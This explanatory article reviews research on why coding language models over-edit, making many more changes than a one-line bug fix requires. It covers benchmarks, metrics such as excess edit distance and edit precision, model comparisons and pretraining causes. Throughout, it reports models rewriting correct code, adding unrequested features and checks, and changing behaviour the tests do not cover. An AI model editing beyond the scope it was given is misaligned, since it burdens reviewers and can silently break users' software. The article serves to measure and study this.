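# Why language models rewrite whole programs when asked to fix one line

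## What it means for a model to do more than a repair request asks

A large language model is a computer system that learns from a very large body of text to produce text, including program code. Programmers use these models to write new programs and to change existing ones. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) reports that the second use, instructed code editing, makes up roughly 19% of real-world interactions with coding assistants. When the change is a small repair, the model often returns much more than the repair. Over-completion is the general term for producing more code than a request asked for.

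Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) begin *When Models Edit Too Much* with a buggy function that can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, deleted 5 lines and inserted 60. Both versions pass the same five tests, so a benchmark that looks only at test results would score them equally. Among models whose five answers to this problem all passed, the median number of inserted lines per model ranged from 2 to 60.

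The words for describing such a case come from ordinary software practice. Take a function that should add up a list of prices but skips the last one:

```
 def total(prices):
     result = 0
-    for i in range(len(prices) - 1):
+    for i in range(len(prices)):
         result += prices[i]
     return result
```

This display is a diff, in which a minus sign marks a deleted line, a plus sign marks an inserted one, and unmarked lines are unchanged. A change to one line therefore appears as one deletion and one insertion. This patch has a single hunk, which is a contiguous block of changed lines. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs a function on a known input and checks the result. A test for this function might pass in the prices 2, 3 and 5 and expect 10, but the buggy version returns 5.

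A minimal patch is the smallest set of changes that makes a buggy program correct. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally. Let *C* be the buggy program, *E* a set of line edits, and *F* a function that equals 1 when a program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A minimal patch is then a set *E* with the fewest edits such that *F*(apply(*E*, *C*)) = 1. Several patches can tie for smallest. The definition also depends on the quality of the tests, since a patch that passes a weak set of tests without fixing the bug would count as a correction.

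### Three forms of over-completion

The most familiar form of over-completion is rewriting lines that were already correct. In an example from *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, GPT-5.2 receives a faulty binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list, and rewrites the entire program. Zhu and colleagues describe a subtler case, in which the main bug in a fruit-counting program was in its guard, the check that handles empty input. DeepSeek V3.2 fixed the guard but also replaced the counting code with its own dictionaries and loops, in effect solving the original task again. A working repair that changes more existing code than the bug required is called an over-edit. Researchers have measured over-editing more closely than any other form of over-completion.

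Models also add features nobody requested. One faulty plotting program needed only a sample count of 1,000 and the right index for its colour bar. DeepSeek V3.2 added scatter points, an analytic curve, lines for the mean and standard deviation, a legend and a grid. More often, models add precautions. Another program needed one check loosened to accept numbers stored as text. GPT-5.5 added JSON parsing, separate handling for strings, lists and single values, a check for non-finite numbers, extra error handling and new plot labels.

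Models tend to rewrite existing code and add new code in the same diff. Zhu and colleagues collected 530 working repairs from five leading models, all far from the minimal patch, and had GPT-5.5 label them, allowing several labels per repair. About 64% added broad validation or fallbacks, 63% re-solved the task, and 24% added polish to plots or reports. Because the sample included only the bulkiest repairs, these percentages describe severe over-editing and don't measure how often over-editing happens.

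OpenAI acknowledges the tendency in its documentation. Its *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide* cautions that the model may produce more code than a minimal interface specification calls for, and suggests an explicit ban: "No extra features, no added components, no UX embellishments." The guidance for its current models is milder. *Using GPT-6.2* says GPT-6.2 Astra writes more efficient code than its predecessors, but it still advises developers to specify how narrow a change should be and supplies wording to discourage needless helper functions and abstraction.

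Writing past the requested end is the oldest form of doing more than asked, and it follows from how a model generates text. A model reads and writes in tokens, such as words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given all the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A selection rule then picks one (greedy decoding always takes the most probable), the software appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This loop stops only when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit, and nothing in it checks whether a function is finished.

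In *MultiPL-E* (2022), a study of code generation across programming languages, the early code model InCoder received only the first line of a function called "mean". It wrote that function, then added functions for the variance, the standard deviation and several other things. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *When to Stop?*, collected 2,000 answers from five code models and had three experienced programmers mark where the useful code ended. They found surplus functions, unrequested test code, and comments that repeated until the length limit. In one case, CodeLlama-7B completed the function correctly in a single line, then kept writing until it reached the limit.

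Software can remove much of this surplus mechanically. The evaluation in *MultiPL-E* uses stop sequences, strings that end generation as soon as they appear. For a Python function, the stop sequence can be a new line that begins with "def", because it marks the start of the next function. No similar method works on GPT-5.4's 60 lines, because they are inside the function the user wanted back, and separating the repair from the rest requires understanding both.

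### Returning the bug unchanged

Models can also change too little. In *Syntax Is Not Enough*, Samant (2025) trained CodeT5-small, which is tiny by current standards at 60.5 million parameters, on 52,364 pairs of buggy and corrected Java methods. The model wrote valid Java about 94% of the time, but in 8 of the 10 outputs that Samant inspected by hand, it returned the buggy method word for word.

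Ten outputs from one very small model are weak evidence of how common this is, but Samant's explanation is more useful. A corrected method usually differs from the buggy one by a few tokens, so a model that copies its input will predict nearly every token correctly. Its training loss, which measures its prediction errors, will be low even though the bug is still there. Samant also blames the model's size and a dataset that replaced meaningful variable names with placeholders. If the explanation about copying is right, training a model to predict tokens does not by itself produce rewriting, and training it on pairs of old and new code can lead it to copy instead. Any explanation that traces over-completion to token prediction therefore has to account for the text the model was trained on.

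Some evidence suggests that over-editing and failing to repair bugs lie at opposite ends of one scale. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They compared its internal activations on programs it confidently classed as buggy with those on programs it confidently classed as clean, and took the average difference as a direction. When they shifted the activations away from the "buggy" end while the model was looking for bugs, it stopped editing completely, leaving every correct program intact and every faulty one unrepaired. A model can therefore keep its count of changed lines low by repairing nothing, so over-editing has to be measured on repairs that work.

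### What a correct rewrite costs

In most software teams, a colleague reads each diff before it is merged. For the bug that opens Zhu and colleagues' paper, the reviewer would have to check either one changed line or 5 deletions and 60 insertions, depending on the patch. For each extra line, the reviewer must work out what it does, whether the old code did the same, and whether anything else relied on the difference. Zhu and colleagues asked three experienced developers to compare 100 pairs of working patches without knowing which model wrote them. In pairs where a majority had a preference and the patches scored differently on surplus editing, the developers judged the patch with less surplus editing easier to review about 95% of the time, though this result doesn't measure how long the reviews took.

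Passing tests is also weaker assurance for a large rewrite than for a small one, because a large rewrite can change more behaviour that the tests don't cover. One program in the same study logged processor use as separate records, one per line. GPT-5.5 fixed its bugs and passed the tests, but the new version gathered the measurements and wrote them as a single JSON array. A program that read the log line by line would now break, and the person investigating would have little reason to suspect a bug fix that had passed every test.

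More direct evidence that unneeded edits do damage comes from Wang-Lin and colleagues. They had two small models repeatedly search for and fix bugs in programs from coding contests, with no memory of earlier rounds. Many of the programs were correct at the start. In those runs, with greedy decoding and the whole file returned each time, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke a correct program in 16.5% of the rounds that began with one. When the model could make only one search-and-replace edit per round, the figure rose to 29.3%. The harm came from changing code that needed no change, and limiting the model to one edit at a time did not prevent it, so smaller edits are not always safer. Neither model was near the frontier in 2026, and stronger ones may well do less damage.

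Some users would welcome the added checks, and a programmer starting a new project might prefer the 60-line version. But someone who reports a bug in working software has usually asked only for that bug to be fixed.

### Where the behaviour might come from

A coding assistant is first pretrained on an enormous quantity of text, where it learns to predict each token from the tokens before it. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow requests. InCoder showed typical base-model behaviour when it went on from the mean to the standard deviation, since a file that defines one of these functions may well define the others.

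Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests and good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of extending it. Many coding models also go through reinforcement learning from test results. The model attempts a problem several times, software runs the tests on each attempt, and training makes the kinds of answer that passed more likely. If the reward depends on the tests alone, a one-line repair and a 60-line rewrite that both pass get the same reward.

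One hypothesis is that models rewrite mainly because pretraining teaches them a habit of completing programs, which outweighs a user's later request for one change. If so, a model should rewrite even when the request plainly forbids it, and a prompt in which a small patch is the natural continuation should help more than one that only tells the model to limit its changes.

The wording of the request matters as evidence. In the basic condition of the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the user's message is "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The instructions tell the model not to change the function's signature, default arguments or docstring (its built-in description), but they don't mention the rest of the code. A model that rewrites the body hasn't disobeyed any instruction, and the word "complete" might even invite a rewrite. Zhu and colleagues describe over-editing as a mismatch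 in how the task is framed. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* is a better test of the hypothesis because its prompts did ask for minimal edits, and many of the models still made large ones.

Even those cases fit more than one explanation. The main ones are that instruction tuning rewards full and polished answers, that requests leave the permitted scope unclear, that a model which cannot locate the bug may still be able to rewrite the whole function, and that test-based rewards don't penalize extra changes. In experiments in *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), repairs became both more accurate and more bloated under such a reward.

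## How unrequested changes are measured and how many current models make

Test results can't distinguish a small repair from a rewrite, so measuring over-editing also requires comparing how much the model changed with how much it had to change. Because the necessary amount is hard to determine, most researchers deliberately break working programs. If they swap one operator in a correct function, the minimal patch is to swap it back, and they can count any further changes as surplus. They disagree on what to count, however, so the same repair can look mild on one measure and severe on another.

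### One repair, scored several ways

Take an invented repair of a function that should average the values above a limit:

```
 def mean_above(values, limit):
+    if values is None:
+        return None
+    values = list(values)
+    if len(values) == 0:
+        return None
     total = 0
     count = 0
     for v in values:
-        if v >= limit:
+        if v > limit:
             total += v
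             count += 1
     if count == 0:
         return None
     return total / count
```

The buggy version has ten lines and one fault, a ">=" that should be ">". Given the values 1, 2 and 3 and a limit of 1, it returns 2 instead of 2.5. The model corrects the operator and adds five unnecessary lines. The old code already returned None for an empty list, and the new check for missing input hides a caller's mistake that used to raise an error. All the tests pass, so the repair counts as a success on Pass@1, the share of problems for which a single sampled answer passes all tests.

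Zhu and colleagues measure the size of an edit in tokens. They strip out comments and formatting, then count the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn one function body into the other. This count is the Levenshtein distance, and they divide it by the length of the longer body. Call the result *d*. If *C* is the corrupted program, *G* the reference repair and *M* the model's repair, then:

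excess edit distance = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

The buggy body above has 33 tokens, and the minimal patch substitutes one of them, so *d*(*G*, *C*) is 1/33, or 0.03. The model substitutes one token and inserts 23, which brings the body to 56 tokens, so *d*(*M*, *C*) is 24/56, or 0.43. The excess is 0.40.

Their second measure is added cognitive complexity. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard a program's control flow is to follow, with a point for each branch or loop and extra points for nesting. The two new "if" statements make this repair 2 points more complex than the reference. Renaming every variable in the function would have added no points, so the measure is only useful alongside edit distance.

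The measures in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, or PDB, count lines. Edit precision is the share of the model's changed lines that the bug fixes needed, which here is 1 of 6, or 0.17. Bug-level recall is the share of bugs that the model fixed, here 1 of 1. When a program has several bugs, the scoring software checks them one at a time. For bug *i*, it takes the model's edits nearest to that bug, combines them with the reference fixes for all the other bugs, and runs the tests. If they pass, the bug counts as fixed. With *k* bugs, a reference fix of |*E*ᵢ| lines for bug *i*, and |*Ê*| lines changed by the model:

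recall = (number of bugs fixed) / *k*

precision = (sum of |*E*ᵢ| over the fixed bugs) / |*Ê*|

Applied strictly, this measure would penalize a correct fix that takes two lines where the reference takes one. The researchers therefore add a tolerance, ε, set to 2 in their main experiments, and give the model credit for up to |*E*ᵢ| + ε lines per bug if its fix doesn't work without them. The model still gets no credit for the five added lines in the example, because the corrected operator works without them. If it had fixed the operator and renamed the loop variable "v", it would get credit for all three lines that mention the variable, since undoing any one of them would crash the program.

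This scoring can underrate correct repairs. Suppose the model fixed the operator and renamed "total" throughout the function. The edit around the bug would use the new name, but the line that first sets the variable is a separate edit, so the trial program would keep the old name there and crash. The working repair would then score zero on both measures. Among the test-passing repairs in a sample that the PDB researchers inspected by hand, 16.5% had imperfect recall, and 70% of those were correct repairs that had rewritten too much for the software to match them to the bugs.

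The metric in *QiMeng-PRepair*, fix_p@k, folds correctness and size into one criterion. A repair counts only if it passes the tests and changes at most *p* times as many lines as the reference. The invented repair changes six lines where the reference changes one, so it fails even fix_2, which allows twice the reference. The "@k" part gives the model *k* tries. If *c* of *n* sampled repairs meet the criterion, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* tries does is

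1 − (*n* − *c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*),

which for a single try is just *c*/*n*. Adding a size limit can change a model's score enormously. GPT-4, now an old model, passed the tests on 84.5% of single tries at a set of Python repairs, and 60.7% of tries also met fix_2. For repairs in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, those figures were 69.5% and 5.8%.

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents 105 hand-written editing tasks and an earlier measure, ExcessCode, that needs no reference patch. ExcessCode is the fraction of changed lines that the tests never execute. If the only test of the example function uses the values 1, 2 and 3, the two added "return None" lines never run, so ExcessCode is 2/6. Adding a test with an empty list lowers it to 1/6, although the edit is the same. ExcessCode also doesn't count unneeded code that the tests run, so it probably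 understates over-editing by a wide margin.

### Over-editing after a plain request

Zhu and colleagues built their experiment from 400 problems in BigCodeBench, a collection of Python tasks with reference solutions and tests. A script made one or two small changes to each solution, such as replacing "<" with "<=", shifting an index by one or inverting a condition. They kept an altered program only if it failed its tests. The functions average about ten executable lines. Half of the reference repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

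The table gives results for ten of the models, which were simply asked to fix the function and answered without extended reasoning. The two measures of excess cover only repairs that passed the tests. Asking the models to preserve the original code lowers most of the excess figures.

| Model | Tests passed (Pass@1) | Excess edit distance | Added cognitive complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 | 0.08 |
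| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.079 | 0.31 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 0.115 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.0% | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 80.2% | 0.132 | 0.32 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 | 1.56 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 73.8% | 0.397 | 2.88 |

GPT-5.5's excess is more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7, which also passes more tests. Models that pass more tests tend to edit less in this table, but a particular model's excess is hard to predict from its pass rate. GPT-5.5's pass rate is within a percentage point of Mistral Medium 3's, but its excess is more than twice as large.

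Newer models don't reliably make fewer unrequested changes. OpenAI's figures improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, while DeepSeek's got worse over three releases, from 0.20 for V3 to 0.24 for V3.1 and 0.28 for V3.2. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since this study, and extrapolating to them would be risky because the earlier ones changed so unevenly.

A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives a better idea of how often models over-edit, which an average doesn't show. They ran five leading models on an expanded set of 2,000 broken programs and collected 8,195 working repairs. About a third were no larger than the reference patch, and half had an excess of 0.1 or less. A quarter were above 0.3, and 6.5% reached 0.5 or more. So rewrites on the scale of GPT-5.4's 60 inserted lines are unusual, but moderately oversized repairs are common.

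The 6.5% are the 530 bulky repairs whose contents the previous section described. In 34.7% of them, the repair changed what the function returned, its side effects or whether it modified its input, which is especially worrying for anyone whose code calls the function. When five models labelled a sample independently, they agreed only moderately on this category and better on the others. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs and tended to add defensive checks. Without its repairs, the share with defensive checks drops from 64.2% to 53.0%, and the share that re-solved the task rises from 63.2% to 69.7%. Among milder over-edits, where the excess was between 0.1 and 0.3, 34% of repairs added defensive checks and 11% re-solved the task.

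Excess editing also varied with the type of bug. Wrong slice bounds, where the program takes a stretch of a list that starts or ends one place off, led to the largest average excess, at 0.353. Wrong list indices followed at 0.244, and fixes for inverted conditions added the most complexity. Difficulty doesn't explain this ranking, because models repaired 87.4% of the slice errors, more than any of the other bug types that drew heavy editing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model can take a small boundary error as a sign of careless code and treat the lines around it as unreliable. That would explain the added checks, but they didn't test it.

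Reasoning before answering did not consistently reduce unrequested changes. On repairs where a model passed both with and without reasoning, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most models but not for Claude Opus 4.7. It lowered the added complexity of DeepSeek V3.2's repairs and substantially raised that of GPT-5.5's. Larger models in the Qwen2.5-Coder family generally passed more tests, but the excess rose from 0.108 to 0.127 between the versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

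These measurements depend on edit distance tracking what a developer would recognise as an unnecessary edit, which it seems to do. The three developers who compared pairs of patches for Zhu and colleagues also judged which patch was more faithful to the original code. Excess edit distance agreed with the majority in 96.9% of decided cases, compared with only 69.2% for added cognitive complexity. The choice of distance matters, since CodeBLEU, a widely used similarity score for code, rated a repair that rewrote whole statements as a smaller edit than one that fixed the bug and renamed a few nearby variables. This happened because the renaming broke up long stretches of matching text.

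### Over-editing when the prompt asks for small edits

Zhu and colleagues' plain request left the function's body open to change, whereas the PDB researchers told every model to make minimal edits. PDB's bugs are also less mechanical. The researchers give a language model a correct program, its task description and a category of bug, and the model changes one line to introduce a bug of that kind. They keep the altered program only if it fails the tests. They then combine up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart, so that fixing one is unlikely to affect another. A pilot used simple operator swaps, but leading models scored at least 90% on both tests and precision, which left little difference to compare.

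PDB-SINGLE contains 5,751 of the 7,589 programs made this way, after the removal of 1,838 that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. On this set, GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests 76.1% of the time with an edit precision of 39.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same pass rate, 75.7%, but a precision of 71.8%. Qwen3-Coder-480B had a lower pass rate than either, 70.3%, with a precision of 65.8%. A team that compared these models only by pass rate would not see that GPT-5.1-Codex made many more unneeded changes.

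GPT-5.1-Codex's 39.7% precision partly reflects failed repairs, because the lines a model changes earn no credit if it doesn't fix the bug. But GPT-5.1-Codex fixed 71.7% of the bugs, so failed repairs alone wouldn't bring its precision close to 40%. Removing the easy programs also makes every model look worse. On the full set of 7,589, GPT-5.1-Codex's precision was 50.3%, still the lowest of the nine models.

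The surplus edits differed in kind from those in the first study. Among inspected repairs that fixed every bug but changed too much, 66.8% altered correct code, for example by renaming variables or reordering statements, 9.8% added redundant guards and 7.8% regenerated the whole program. In Zhu and colleagues' sample, 64.2% of repairs contained defensive checks. The two samples aren't really comparable, since one contains only the bulkiest repairs and the other any repair with surplus edits. Still, a request for minimal edits plausibly discourages models mostly from adding code, and does less to stop them from changing existing code.

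Models might behave differently on real bugs than on synthetic ones, so the PDB researchers tried two checks against another benchmark, DebugBench. In the first, GPT-5.1-Codex again combined a high pass rate (90.0%) with the lowest precision of three models (61.9%), although on only 40 programs. In the second, experienced programmers tried to tell PDB's bugs from DebugBench's and were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. However, the paper describes DebugBench as synthetic too, so the second check mostly shows that two sets of artificial bugs look alike and can't establish that PDB's bugs resemble natural ones.

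#### Longer programs and newer models

A harder set, PDB-WILD, has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines. Nearly half come from real software repositories, in files of 110 to 1,222 lines. The set also uses a tighter tolerance, ε = 1.

| Model | Tests passed | Edit precision | Bug-level recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1% | 77.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.8% | 77.8% | 83.4% |
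| GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 60.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 65.3% | 50.5% | 62.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.4% | 45.7% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 68.6% | 37.1% | 59.1% |

GPT-5.5 is far more precise than GPT-5.1-Codex, but its precision is 17 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, though the two pass about as many tests. Gemini's result suggests that a model can keep its edits small without giving up correctness. Opus 4.7 passed more tests than GPT-5.5 in the first study but fewer in this one. The harder bugs may explain the change, but the comparison is also somewhat flawed because Opus 4.7 wrote the bugs in the repository files.

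The two studies used different bugs, prompts and units of measurement, and their rankings only partly agree. In both, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make fewer surplus changes than GPT-5.5, so that difference is unlikely to be due to one benchmark's design. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6 Plus had much less excess than GPT-5.5 in the first study but were less precise than it in the second. This may be partly because edit precision counts failed repairs against a model, while the excess figures cover only repairs that worked.

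#### Repeated attempts and agents

In the results so far, each model had one try. Programmers increasingly use agents, which can run tests and revise their work, and an agent might narrow its edits as it learns where the fault is. The PDB paper tested this on 500 programs. In one setup, a model that failed could revise its answer up to three times while seeing its earlier attempts. In another, it also received the tests and the error messages.

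Both setups raised pass rates and recall. Precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower with the extra feedback than when models revised without it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the best precision of the systems with feedback, at only about 50%.

This result is less surprising given that revision stops as soon as the tests pass, and an error message shows what went wrong but not how many lines the model has changed. Nothing in the process pushes the model back towards the original code. The researchers think that models respond to a failed test by rewriting more broadly. Surplus changes from the first attempt may also stay in later ones, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. An agent with a different stopping rule, such as one that tried to undo each change after the tests passed, might do better.

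### What passing tests can hide

Some of the most realistic editing benchmarks don't measure surplus changes. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), for example, draws on requests from 458 programmers who used an editing tool in their own work. 109 of these requests were turned into tested problems, and translating them into other languages brought the total to 540. Some requests are just "fix this" next to a highlighted passage, or a pasted error message. The best of 40 models, Claude Sonnet 4, solved 64.8% of the problems.

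A solution counts if it passes the tests, whatever else it changes. The programmers typically highlighted about 138 tokens in a file of roughly 4,500, so counting edits outside the highlighted passage would have been a natural measure of unrequested changes. Zhu and colleagues cite Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur's audit of editing benchmarks as evidence that weak tests can miss extraneous edits.

*Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes one kind of unrequested change, called "Extraneous Conditional Logic". The model edits the right place in roughly the right way, but adds conditions or special cases that the developers' own fix didn't need. The patch may pass the available tests even though it departs from what the developers intended.

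Tests can also miss other kinds of bad patches. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied 200 regression bugs from Java and Python projects, meaning a change had broken something that used to work. When they showed models the change that had caused a bug, the models often restored some or all of the old code, and some of those patches passed the tests but were incorrect.

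How often tests miss a bad patch depends heavily on the setting. In the best setup that Ho and colleagues tried, GPT-4o produced patches that passed the tests for 72 of 150 Java bugs, but they judged only 29 of those patches correct. The PDB researchers submitted 216 test-passing repairs of contest problems to the hidden tests on LeetCode, a programming-practice site, which rejected only four. Contest problems have unusually thorough tests, and PDB's programs are nearly correct to begin with. Ho and colleagues' figures are probably closer to what a maintainer of ordinary software would face, although GPT-4o is well behind current models. The four rejected repairs had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones. This is what one would expect if heavy rewriting introduces hidden faults, but four cases are weak evidence.

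A large edit isn't always a bad one. A reviewer for Zhu and colleagues examined 100 working repairs with high excess edit distance and reached a clear verdict on 96. Of these, 79 contained unnecessary edits, and the other 17 (17.7%) were valid fixes that looked very different from the reference. The PDB study also found that 1.9% of the imprecise repairs inspected had fixed real bugs in the reference program, which was supposed to be correct. The scores are therefore a fair basis for comparing models over hundreds of repairs, but weaker evidence that any single patch is bad.

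The estimate that 17.7% of large repairs are legitimate is too low to explain the worst models' averages. If the share were similar for every model, most of GPT-5.5's large repairs would still be over-edits. But the estimate comes from one reviewer and a sample of 100, and the share may differ between models.

### Editing code that another model wrote

Researchers in the studies above compared the models that edited the code but paid little attention to who had written it. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) varied both in *CROCODIL*. They started with functions that developers had changed in real projects written in the programming language Rust. Five models each wrote a version of the old function from a description, with help from a repair loop. The researchers kept the versions that passed the tests, except any that overlapped with the developers' code by more than half, in case the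 model had memorised it. Each model then tried to make the developers' change to every version, including its own.

To compare edits across tasks of very different sizes, the researchers scored the smallest of the five models' edits on each task 0 and the largest 1. Qwen3.5 35B averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on code by the other four. The four models with downloadable weights made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's in 14 of 16 comparisons, and 7 of those differences were statistically significant. In one edit, Olmo 3 7B renamed a variable from "tmp_dir" to "td" in a function that Qwen3.5 had written, although the task didn't involve the name.

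Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't follow the pattern. It made its smallest edits on code by GPT-OSS 20B and edited its own code about as much as other models' code. Zhong and colleagues have no explanation. Haiku was the only closed model in the study, so we can't tell whether it is unusual or whether stronger commercial models generally lack the tendency.

The comparison also includes edits that failed the tests, so some of the differences could come from confused attempts at the task rather than unneeded changes to working code. The models succeeded at writing different functions, so 603 tasks were based on Qwen3.5's code but only 79 on Olmo 3 7B's. Scoring within each task only partly corrects for this. The results cover only single functions in one language.

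Even so, the finding may help explain why models over-edit. If a model changes unfamiliar code more than its own, some of its apparent repairs may just make the code more like what it would have written itself. This is roughly what we would expect if a learned habit of producing likely code competes with the request to leave things alone. But training after pretraining also shapes a model's coding style, so the result can't show where the model learned the habit.

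## How next-token prediction favours a whole program over a patch

Pretraining could make a model more likely to return a complete function than a patch, and more prone to altering code as it writes that function out again. Only the second is over-editing, since a model that returns the whole function but copies every correct line exactly has still made a minimal edit.

### What the training loss measures

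During pretraining, the model reads a text of *N* tokens and, at each position, gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning the Objective of LLM-based Program Repair*, write the loss as

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. The loss on a token is 0.01 nats if the model gives the right token a probability of 0.99, and 4.6 nats if it gives it 0.01. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over trillions of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this average, so a perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

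The same probabilities govern what the model writes. If the prompt is *c* and the answer *y* has *m* tokens, the probability of that exact answer is

*P*(*y* | *c*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *c*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*ₘ | *c*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. This doesn't assume that the tokens are independent. The total loss of the answer, in nats, is the number of tokens times the average loss per token.

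Neither formula contains a term for the size of a diff, and every token has the same weight. This matters for repair because most of a corrected program is unchanged code. In the three collections of edits measured in *Copy-as-Decode* (Liu, 2026), copying whole lines from the input could supply 74–98% of the tokens in the correct output, and copying shorter runs as well could supply 91–99%. *How Should Diffusion Language Models Edit Code?* (2026) gives similar proportions for a set of code edits, where the median example keeps 160 tokens and has an edit distance of 26.

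Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *PAFT* that standard fine-tuning on pairs of faulty and corrected code gives a model no explicit signal about which tokens to keep. If Samant is right that such pairs reward copying, they do give an implicit signal. How much of this copying a model learns in pretraining depends on how often the text puts old and new versions side by side.

### Whole files are common and paired fixes are rare

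*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, a 2026 Nvidia paper by Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, reports that pretraining collections have mostly presented code as individual files. A snapshot of a software project contains each file only in its final state. Training on snapshots therefore exposes a model to many complete functions, but rarely to a faulty one next to its correction. Xu and colleagues note that the training data may include both versions of a program without ever presenting them as a pair.

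*Seed-Coder* (2025), from ByteDance, gives unusually detailed figures for an 8-billion-parameter model pretrained on 6 trillion tokens. The first 5 trillion came from individual files and web pages. The developers added commits, which are recorded changes to a project, only in the final trillion. They collected 74 million commits from 140,000 projects and reduced them to about 100 billion tokens, which is less than 2% of the model's training if it saw each commit once. The pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in *Every Sample Matters* (2025) came to only 8 billion tokens.

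Paired fixes are rare in training because model developers have given them a small share of the data, not because too few exist. *Directional Diffusion-Style Code Editing Pre-training* (2025) draws on CommitPack, a public collection with 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages.

Quality filters may add to the imbalance. Seed-Coder's developers had a language model rate code files for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, trained a smaller model to imitate the ratings, and discarded roughly the lowest-rated tenth of the files. The criteria favour reasonable commenting, consistent names, and "complete and meaningful functionality". A model trained on the remaining files would plausibly learn to write finished, tidy code, even when a user wants only one operator changed. The developers didn't test whether the filtering affects how models edit code.

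The share of edits in training data has started to grow. Many coding models now go through midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining and instruction tuning. Nvidia's midtraining mixture includes 217 billion tokens of pull requests (41% of the total), many with the bug reports that prompted them, and another 16 billion tokens of multi-file edits and file histories. Singhal and colleagues report that GLM-5's training data included 160 billion tokens built from about 10 million pairs of bug reports and pull requests. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) used about 50 billion tokens of patches.

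If a shortage of paired fixes were the main cause of over-editing, midtraining of this kind should reduce it. Nobody outside the leading companies can check this properly, because most of them don't publish their training mixtures. Singhal and colleagues found that midtraining helped models complete software tasks, but they didn't measure how much code the models changed.

Even this new data gives mixed training in making small patches. Nvidia's team removed pull requests that had no linked bug report and changed three lines or fewer. But it also used a language model to find pull requests that did much more than the bug report asked, and then narrowed or removed them. One of the team's formats shows the affected files before and after a change, but in the new files the loss counts only the changed lines and two lines of context. This format therefore gives the model little practice at copying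 long unchanged stretches.

Datasets built for program repair also contain many large edits. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 1,535 pairs of faulty and corrected programs. The median correction changed 11 lines, with insertions and deletions counted separately, and only 29% changed five or fewer.

### Copying a program one token at a time

Suppose a function has 110 tokens and two of them are wrong, both on the same ten-token line. A model that returns the whole function has to reproduce 108 tokens and change two.

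The old function is in the prompt, so at each step its next token is a strong candidate. Other candidates are tokens that often appear at that point in similar code. Say the old body begins with "total = 0". Many functions begin by checking their input, so "if" also has some probability. If the software selects "total", copying continues. If it selects "if", the next tokens depart from the old code, and a likely continuation is "values is None", followed by a line that returns early or raises an error. One selection can therefore lead to several added lines, each likely given the ones before it.

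The model may then go back to "total = 0" and reproduce the rest, which leaves an otherwise faithful copy of the function with a needless check at the top. Other unnecessary changes force the model to make more. If it writes "result = 0" instead, it has to use the new name in every later line that mentions the variable, or the function will crash.

In pretraining, a language model predicts each token from text that a person wrote, a method known as teacher forcing. When it answers a request, it predicts from its own earlier output. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors build up under these conditions in older models such as GPT-2, and that perplexity doesn't capture the build-up. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) argues mathematically that earlier drift adds to later error. Both papers are about mistakes, and an unnecessary check in code that passes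 every test isn't a mistake in their sense, but the model conditions on an unneeded line in the same way as on a wrong one.

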